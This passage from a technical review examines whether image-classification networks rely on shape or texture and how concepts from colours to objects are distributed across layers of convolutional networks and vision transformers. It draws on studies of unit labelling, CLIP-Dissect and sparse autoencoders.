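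The most informative experiment used silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. When the researchers scrambled the parts, which left many of the local edges intact, human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the local contours and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks failed. Silhouettes have no surface texture, so the networks must have used local shape.

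### Networks that see only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use global shape. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 with many 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters, so each unit responds to only a small square of the image. The network calculates the evidence for each class in every square and averages it over the image, so the positions of the squares don't affect the answer.

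Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50. They tested each network on new images of the kind it was trained on, and the table shows how often the correct label was among its top five predictions.

| Network | Width of the squares (pixels) | Ordinary photographs | Repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
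| BagNet-17 | 17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

BagNet-17 classifies ordinary photographs about as well as AlexNet, using only squares that each cover less than 1% of the image. A network can therefore do this well on ImageNet without recognising whole objects. Ordinary networks may still use the whole object, but Brendel and Bethge found signs that VGG-16 largely ignores it. When they scrambled photographs with a program that preserves local patterns but destroys their arrangement, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the images very hard to recognise. However, the program matches statistics of a network's own activations, which may have made its images unusually easy for VGG-16. Deeper networks combined information from distant parts of the image more than VGG-16 did.

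A small square can also contain more than texture. The strongest evidence for animals often came from eyes and legs, and BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks. They often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because many of the photographs show an angler holding the fish. Raters who saw the whole photographs would wrongly write "fish", and their mistake would have nothing to do with scales or any other texture.

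These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they concern networks from 2012 to 2015 or networks modelled on them. Later networks often score higher on shape. Hermann and colleagues raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 to 62% with changes such as blurring and recolouring the training photographs. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three networks from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and three from DINOv2, a family trained without labels. On the images from 2018, all three DINOv2 networks and one of the OpenCLIP networks showed a significant bias towards shape.

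### Shape and texture, layer by layer

All of these tests use a network's final answer, whereas raters name units in the layers before it. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, examined those layers directly. They repainted photographs with five textures and measured how each unit's responses to paired images correlated. Some pairs showed the same photograph in two textures, and others two photographs in the same texture. A unit that responds to shape should respond alike to both images in the first kind of pair, and one that responds to texture to both images in the second. From these correlations they estimated the share of each layer that represents each property.

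| AlexNet layer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 17.0% | 35.0% |
| conv2 | 20.7% | 27.2% |
| conv3 | 20.6% | 27.0% |
| conv4 | 21.2% | 25.8% |
| conv5 | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| pool5 | 21.7% | 23.8% |
| fc6 | 18.8% | 28.7% |
| fc7 | 18.0% | 30.6% |

The balance shifts towards shape up to pool5 and back towards texture in fc6 and fc7, but texture has the larger share in every layer. AlexNet produces its final answer after fc7, so its texture bias probably overstates how much the conv5 units that people named depend on texture. The percentages depend on how the method converts correlations into shares, so the changes between layers are more informative. Some of the texture share may be due to colour, since repainting changes both.

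The researchers also trained a small network on the activations of one ResNet-50 stage at a time. They trained it to mark which pixels belonged to an object or, in a separate test, to name the object at each pixel. Scores are average IoUs.

| ResNet-50 stage | Shape share | Texture share | Marking objects | Naming objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 44.7% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 52.7% | 6.4% |
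| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 59.6% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 70.8% | 33.9% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 70.6% | 50.9% |

An object's silhouette can be decoded from much earlier layers than its category. Islam and colleagues were surprised by how much shape information the early stages contain. However, the last stage of an untrained network scored 48.0% for marking objects, higher than stage 1 of the trained network, so some of this information may not come from learning.

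Although silhouettes can be read out, naming the objects seems to depend on texture. An additional network that named objects from the last stage of the ImageNet-trained network scored only 8.5% on repainted photographs. But the additional network had learned from ordinary photographs, where it could rely on texture, so it may have ignored usable information about shape.

The units also do not divide neatly into shape and texture types. Switching off the 300 most shape-specific of the 2,048 units in the last stage lowered the naming score from 50.9% to 38.0%. Switching off the 300 most texture-specific units lowered it to 37.6%, and switching off 300 units specific to neither lowered it to 40.0%.

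Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used artificial images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained linear classifiers to read each property from the upper layers of untrained and trained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50. In the untrained networks, the classifiers could read all three properties above chance, colour best and texture worst. Training a network on one property made that property easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. The other properties became harder to read but did not disappear. In AlexNet, they became even harder to read through the fully connected layers.

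When shape and texture predicted the correct answer equally well, the networks favoured shape, so a preference for texture is not built into these architectures. Hermann and colleagues attribute it mainly to the training images and how they are cropped. They also found that the late layers of ImageNet-trained networks contain more information about shape than the final answers reflect. A network can therefore represent the shape of a cat in an image of a cat with elephant skin and still classify the image as an elephant.

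### Removing one cue at a time

Tests with conflicting cues show which cue a network favours, but they don't measure how much it needs either one in an ordinary photograph. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add three objections to the experiment with the 2018 images. First, the borrowed textures also contain colours and pieces of contour. Second, they fill the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage in a network that adds up evidence over the whole image. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

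The experiment with filled silhouettes fits the objection about the background. Its images had texture only inside the object, and VGG-19 preferred texture in only 58% of them, compared with 83% for VGG-16 in the other study. The two studies used different networks and images, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version and chose from a list of written names. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

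| | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that older convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The 28% is hard to explain if the networks use only texture, because each of the 36 tiles is about 37 pixels wide and the fur inside it is unchanged. Shuffling should have little effect on a network that only adds up patches of fur. But shuffling also creates long straight seams between the tiles, which could confuse a network that relies on texture.

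The two treatments may differ in strength, so the table does not show that ResNet-50 needs shape more than texture. On Burgert and colleagues' measures, similar smoothing left 52% of the texture, while shuffling 6 by 6 tiles left 18% of the shape. These figures aren't on a common scale either, because the shape measure compares edges at the same position, so its score drops even when an edge has only moved. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that people and newer networks tolerate every one of these changes better than the basic ResNet-50 does.

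Kim, Lee and colleagues agree that the 2018 images are unreliable, but object that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for low-level texture. In their own study, 88 people tried to identify the shape or the texture in such images. Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People's shape bias of 96% may therefore partly reflect textures they could not recognise.

Their replacement shows each cue separately and ranks the correct answer among all of the network's possible answers. An image scores 1 if the correct answer ranks first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. For a standard ResNet-50, texture accounted for 49% of the combined shape and texture scores, compared with a texture preference of 77% on the older images. All six OpenCLIP and DINOv2 networks preferred shape.

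However, the shapes come from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and the textures from ten others, such as strawberries. The researchers also chose classes that networks recognise well from the relevant cue. A balanced score therefore partly reflects this choice of classes, and it cannot show whether a network recognises a dog by its outline or its coat.

### A test for one "dog" unit

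The question about a named unit needs a test on that unit. One could start with 30 photographs of dogs that played no part in naming it and make five images from each:

- the dog with its fur;
- the same dog with the fur smoothed away, leaving the outline, eyes and nose;
- a cushion covered in that dog's fur;
- the same cushion with a plain surface;
- the furry dog cut into pieces and rearranged, with the face left whole.

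Each hypothesis about the unit predicts a different pattern of responses.

| Image | Responds to fur | Responds to a dog's face | Responds to a whole dog's shape | Needs fur and shape together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry dog | high | high | high | high |
| Smooth dog | low | high | high | low |
| Furry cushion | high | low | low | low |
| Plain cushion | low | low | low | low |
| Rearranged furry dog | high | high | low | low |

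Real units will often fall between these columns, so we can compare their responses on a scale where the average response to the plain cushion is 0 and the average response to the furry dog is 1. If the furry cushion scores 0.7 and the smooth dog 0.2, fur accounts for most of the response, and the remaining 0.1 comes from the combination of fur and dog shape. If both score 0.1, the combination accounts for 0.8, and neither "fur" nor "dog shape" alone is a good name for the unit.

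The dog must be small enough to fit inside the unit's measured receptive field, which is about 70 pixels wide on average at pool5. Shrinking the dog also makes its fur finer, so the cushion's fur should come from the shrunken image. The cushion should cover the same area as the dog. The unit's peak response is a better measure than its average response, because a pattern that fills more of the image would raise the average.

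Raters should confirm that they see a dog in the smooth version and none in the cushion. Even then, a unit might respond weakly to the smooth dog only because the image looks artificial. Natural photographs of hairless dogs and fur coats would help rule this out. Running the test on conv3 and conv5 units with the same name would show whether shape matters more in the later layer.

### If many "dog" units respond to fur

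If the test found that many units labelled as dog detectors respond to fur, late layers would still carry more accessible information about objects than early ones, since fur is good evidence of an animal. The scores for naming objects from ResNet-50's successive stages would also remain valid. The order from simple to complex patterns could still hold, because a unit that distinguishes a spaniel's coat from a bear's detects something more specific than a conv1 unit that responds to stripes, even if both respond to textures.

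If these units respond to texture, the claim that they respond to dogs whatever their surface would be false. Many of the conv5 units that people classified as objects should then be classified as textures, and the rise in object names from conv1 to conv5 would partly reflect a habit of naming a texture after the thing it covers. "Dog fur" would describe such a unit better than "dog", and would also predict its response to a fur rug.

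Fur units would not show whether late layers represent lamps, cars or beds as objects or as textures, because these objects come in many colours and materials. The filled silhouettes suggest that shape matters more for such objects, at least in VGG-19. A study of late layers should therefore test units for manufactured objects separately from units for animals. ImageNet-trained networks may give too much weight to texture because they have many dog units.

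## Whether the order holds in other architectures and under other training

Later layers in a convolutional network have wider receptive fields, follow more processing steps, and are closer to the output the network was trained to produce. Because these changes happen together, any of them could explain why colour concepts are common in early layers and object concepts in late ones.

If narrow receptive fields prevent early layers from representing objects, the order should disappear in a network whose first layer uses the whole image. If objects take more steps to compute than colours, the order should remain in such a network. If the training task determines what late layers represent, two networks of the same design should form different concepts when they learn different tasks. More than one of these explanations could be true, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

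### Four convolutional designs

Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection to layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. In all four networks, later layers had more object and scene detectors. The order therefore holds beyond AlexNet, but its cause can't be determined from this comparison, because receptive field size and the number of processing steps both increase with depth in all four networks.

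ResNet's last convolutional layer had the largest number of unique detectors, followed by those of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper networks are more interpretable. However, the last convolutional layer has 2,048 units in ResNet-152 and 256 in AlexNet, and VGG had the most unique detectors per unit. When Zhou and colleagues tripled conv5 to 768 units in a modified AlexNet, the layer matched many more concepts, although the network's accuracy hardly changed. Some of ResNet's lead is therefore probably due to width.

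### The same layer after different training

Zhou and colleagues also examined twelve self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels. The tasks included colourising grey photographs, putting shuffled pieces of an image back in place and predicting the sound that accompanies a video frame. All but one of the networks were based on AlexNet, so their conv5 units are similar in depth and receptive field to those of an AlexNet trained on labelled scenes.

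The self-supervised networks formed many texture detectors in conv5 but relatively few object detectors. This is good evidence that a late position in the network is not enough to produce object detectors. Those that did form often suited the training task. For example, the network trained on sounds had units for people and cars, which are common sources of sound.

The colourising network formed almost no colour detectors. Zhou and colleagues conclude that units represent the concepts a task requires. But this network receives only grey images and can at best guess their colours, so the result reflects its input at least as much as its task.

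Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to write captions, and it formed many object detectors without object labels, as the networks trained on scenes had.

Retraining a network on a new task can change what some of its late units match. Zhou and colleagues retrained an AlexNet on scenes after it had been trained on ImageNet objects. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed. The old and new concepts of the changed units usually looked alike: 47 pairs had a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 a similar colour. Only 13 pairs were similar types of object, and the other eight had no clear similarity. One unit that had matched white dogs matched "white" and "crystalline" during retraining and ended up matching waterfalls.

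### No texture stage during training

Zhou and colleagues found no sign that late units repeated the order across layers over time, becoming texture or material detectors before object or part detectors. They measured conv5 at intervals while an AlexNet learned to recognise scenes. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the training photographs.

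Individual units did change, but not from texture to object. Two of the six units that Zhou and colleagues followed matched roads at first, then one came to match cars and the other aeroplanes. A weak match to a texture could have gone unnoticed, because units below the IoU cut-off get no label.

This result seems to conflict with the suspicion of Zimmermann and colleagues that ResNet-50 first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them. They inferred this from how easy the units were to understand, without sorting them into categories, and they studied a different network, so both findings may be correct.

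### How vision transformers differ

A standard vision transformer cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares and represents each as a list of 768 numbers. In each of its 12 blocks, a step called attention adds information from all the other squares to each square's list, with weights that depend on what the squares contain. A small network then processes each list separately. A unit is one of the 768 numbers, and its activation map shows its value for every square.

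This design doesn't limit early layers to small regions, so it tests the receptive-field explanation, but only if those layers do draw on larger regions.

### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a word

Most layer-by-layer evidence about units in transformers comes from CLIP-Dissect, the automatic labelling method of Oikarinen and Weng. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP compares every image in a collection with every word on a list and scores how well they match.
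2. The network under study processes the same images, and the program records each unit's average response over its activation map.
3. For each unit, the program picks the word with the highest score:

score(word) = log p(word | B) − λ log p(word)

B is the set of images that activate the unit most strongly. The first term is high if the word fits all of them well according to CLIP. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises words that also fit the top images of other units in the layer. The program uses the top 100 images and gives lower-ranked ones slightly less weight.

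Suppose p is 0.4 for "animal" on a unit's top images and 0.2 on average across the layer, while the values for "spaniel" are 0.3 and 0.01. With λ = 1, "animal" scores log(0.4/0.2) = 0.7 and "spaniel" scores log(0.3/0.01) = 3.4. The program chooses "spaniel", although "animal" fits the images slightly better.

Each unit in the final layer stands for one class, so its correct label is known. Choosing from the 1,000 ImageNet class names, CLIP-Dissect picked exactly the right one for 95% of these units in ResNet-50. But most of these classes are objects, so the test gives little evidence of how well it labels colours and textures.

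The method is weaker on early units because it compares words with whole images and ignores where in the image a unit responds. It labelled one conv1 unit in ResNet-152 "zebra", although the unit probably responds to stripes. It also missed the background when labelling another unit that responds to white backgrounds. Mistakes like "zebra" give early units the names of objects and animals, so they would tend to hide the order from colour to object rather than create it.

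### What raters made of the words

In the smaller of the two rater tests of CLIP-Dissect's labels, a yes counted as 1, a maybe as 0.5 and a no as 0.

| Average score | conv1 | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (trained on scenes) | 0.805 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.410 | 0.695 |
| ResNet-50 (trained on objects) | 0.815 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.640 | 0.695 |

With 50 units per layer, each score probably has a standard error of around 0.05, so the gap between conv1 and layer4 is uncertain in either network alone. The dip in the middle layers is clearer, although it comes at a different point in each network.

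Oikarinen and Weng also looked at images further down the units' rankings. Labels for colours and other low-level concepts still fitted many images in a unit's top 1% and 5%, while labels for high-level concepts often did not. This is partly because the collection contains fewer images of any one object than of any one colour.

Evaluators gave units with a CLIP-Dissect score above 0.16 an average rating of 0.75, and the rest an average of 0.53. If 0.16 is the cut-off for a reliable label, as these ratings were used to set it, 70% of the units in ResNet-18 and 78% of those in ResNet-50 have one. The evaluators rated only ResNet units, so their ratings don't show how well the method labels the early layers of a transformer.

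### Four transformers and a ResNet-50

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to label the units in every block of four transformers and in five layers of a ResNet-50. The transformers each have 12 blocks of 768 units and differ only in their training. The researchers sorted the labels into categories and calculated each category's share of the labelled units in every layer.

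Colours were the largest category in the first layer of all four transformers and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers. Objects, machines, plants and animals started with small shares and dominated the late layers. Each network had fewer than 100 different labels in its early layers and about twice as many in its late ones. In the first layer of the supervised transformer, for example, 19 units had the label "green", whereas in late layers a label seldom applied to more than two units.

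| Transformer | Training | Differences from the common pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Predict human labels | Most different labels |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | About 25% of labelled late units named after activities, such as golf |
| DINOv2 | Learn from 142 million images without labels | Places and activities peak in the middle layers, and objects rise steeply in the last |
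| Masked autoencoder (MAE) | Fill in hidden parts of images | Almost half of labelled middle units are textures; fewest different labels |

The two partial exceptions, DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder, both learned without labels or captions. The masked autoencoder has many texture units, as the self-supervised AlexNets did, and texture is useful for filling in missing patches.

*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) found another effect of this kind of training. It measured how closely each layer's representation of colour matches people's in eleven networks, and the match weakened towards the output in all but the two masked autoencoders. Yet in *From Colors to Classes*, the last layer of the masked autoencoder, too, had almost no colour units left. As with concept directions in convolutional networks, a layer can apparently still represent colour when few of its individual units are labelled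 with a colour.

ResNet-50 showed the same order, with colours first, textures in the middle and objects late. Its middle layers had more texture units than the transformers' middle layers, which already had more units for objects and natural things. Narrow receptive fields might explain this difference if they delay objects in convolutional networks. But ResNet-50 was also trained on different images, which could explain it too.

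### How far to trust the categories

A model supplied all the labels in this study, and no raters checked them. Dorszewski and colleagues used Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT to help sort the 1,450 label words into categories, then corrected the results by hand. Each word went into exactly one category, whatever images had produced it. "Orange" is always a colour, even for a unit that responds to the fruit, and "zebra" would be an animal even for a unit that responds to stripes. The researchers acknowledge that other people might sort some words differently, but they expect the main result to hold.

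As with Broden's dictionary, the number of different labels rises partly because the list has 45 words for colours but 449 for objects and machines.

The researchers kept only units whose CLIP-Dissect score was above the average for their layer. In the transformers, between 40% and 43% of units passed on average. In ResNet-50, the numbers that passed in each layer were 32, 92, 209, 423 and 893, or between 36% and 50% of the layer's units. These shares are similar because the threshold moves with the scores. If every score in a late layer doubled, the average would double too, and the same units would pass. The study therefore can't show whether late layers are easier to label than early ones.

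Dorszewski and colleagues mention this limitation and report that using a fixed threshold does not change the results by category. The percentages still describe only labelled units, which excludes nearly 60% of units in the transformers. Colours could be more common among the excluded units in late layers than the charts suggest.

The researchers also retrained three of the transformers on new tasks, which tests the effect of training within one architecture. After training on eight types of blood cell, the networks had more units for colours and textures and fewer for objects, animals and activities. After training on 200 bird species, colour units again became more common, but units for natural things increased only slightly on average. CLIP-Dissect still used everyday photographs to label these units, so the labels may not describe what the units respond to in pictures of blood cells.

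### Sparse features in place of units

Transformer units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a one-word label unreliable. Sparse autoencoders address this by splitting a layer's activity into more specific features. In one common version:

z = TopK(W(x − b)), x̂ = Vz + b

Here x is the list of 768 numbers for one square, and z is a much longer list of features. TopK keeps the k largest values in z and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and V and the offset b so that the reconstruction x̂ is as close as possible to x.

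*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of a supervised transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers inspected 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all, and sorted them by hand into categories such as line, colour, texture and object. All three networks progressed from colours and lines in early layers to objects and other meaningful concepts in late ones. So the order does not depend on studying single units or on having CLIP choose the labels.

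The sorting may still be biased towards object names in late layers. The annotators saw the images and patches that most strongly activated each feature, along with the names of related ImageNet classes. According to the paper, this class information is especially helpful for late features. An annotator who sees "Granny Smith" beside a set of green, round patches is more likely to classify the feature as an object.

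Sixteen non-experts also judged whether features and ordinary units were interpretable, without knowing which was which. They found features more interpretable than units in every layer. Early and late layers generally scored higher than middle ones, as they did in the ratings of CLIP-Dissect's labels. Some features in middle layers responded to things that are hard to put into words, such as the narrow space between two objects.

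Similar work on other transformers reports the same order. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes colours and simple textures in the early layers of a larger, 24-layer CLIP network, objects in the middle layers and scenes towards the end. This is the researchers' summary of what they saw rather than a count.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used WordNet's hierarchy of object names instead of human sorting. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet group that contains them all. The feature's coverage is the share of the group's classes that activate it. A feature activated by six of the eight classes in its group has a coverage of 0.75.

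In layer 24 of a 40-layer DINOv2, most features were active either for a single class or for many unrelated ones. Features that matched a broader group became more common in later layers. Layer 36 had 90 features that covered every class in a group, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. A network can therefore form broad object categories without labels, though the self-supervised AlexNets showed little sign of this. DINOv2 is also much larger than those networks and learned from far more images, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast. The study can't show where colours or textures appear, because it measured coverage only for object classes.

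### Receptive fields or processing steps?

The order from colour to object persists in transformers, so it doesn't require an architecture that limits early layers to small regions. However, early layers in transformers still work mostly with small regions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a first-layer feature for L-shaped corners that is active only if the whole corner falls inside one of the square patches the image is divided into. Training has evidently produced narrow receptive fields even though the architecture doesn't require them. Transformers therefore don't show what early layers would represent if they used the whole image.

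*From Edges to Depth* (2026) gives more direct evidence that some properties need more steps than others. It used linear classifiers and similar models to read two properties from each of a transformer's 12 layers. Object boundaries were easiest to read at layer 5, and distance from the camera at layer 8. Every layer can use information from the whole image, so the delay suggests that distance takes more computation. Both properties became harder to read in the last layer. The paper attributes this to that layer's specialisation in ImageNet classes, which would make it an effect of the training task.

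The study of 6,600 features also traced how some of them develop. In one example, features for colour contrast in the first layer contribute to a line feature in the second, which contributes to curve features in the third and fourth. In another, a photograph of a Granny Smith apple activates mainly features for green in the first six layers, followed by features for round shapes, then one for round fruit, and finally one for that variety of apple. These examples show in detail how a network can assemble an object from simpler patterns, but they are individual cases, and the researchers estimated the links between features rather than testing each one by removal.

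The number of processing steps a concept needs can change during training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, tracked sparse features across layers and training time, recording the layer in which each feature was easiest to detect. Most shifts between layers happened early in training, and features moved towards earlier layers more often than towards later ones. Deeper layers also settled sooner than shallow ones, so the network does not simply build its later layers on finished early ones. A concept that first appears in a late layer may therefore need fewer steps than that layer suggests.

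Object features may form late because early layers see only small parts of the image, or because forming them takes many steps. To separate these causes, researchers could train a 12-block transformer and two variants on the same images and task. One variant would limit attention in the early blocks to neighbouring patches, and the other would have only four blocks. If narrow receptive fields delay object features, those features should appear later in the variant with limited attention than in the original. If object features need many steps, the four-block network should form fewer of them, even though all its blocks can use the whole image.
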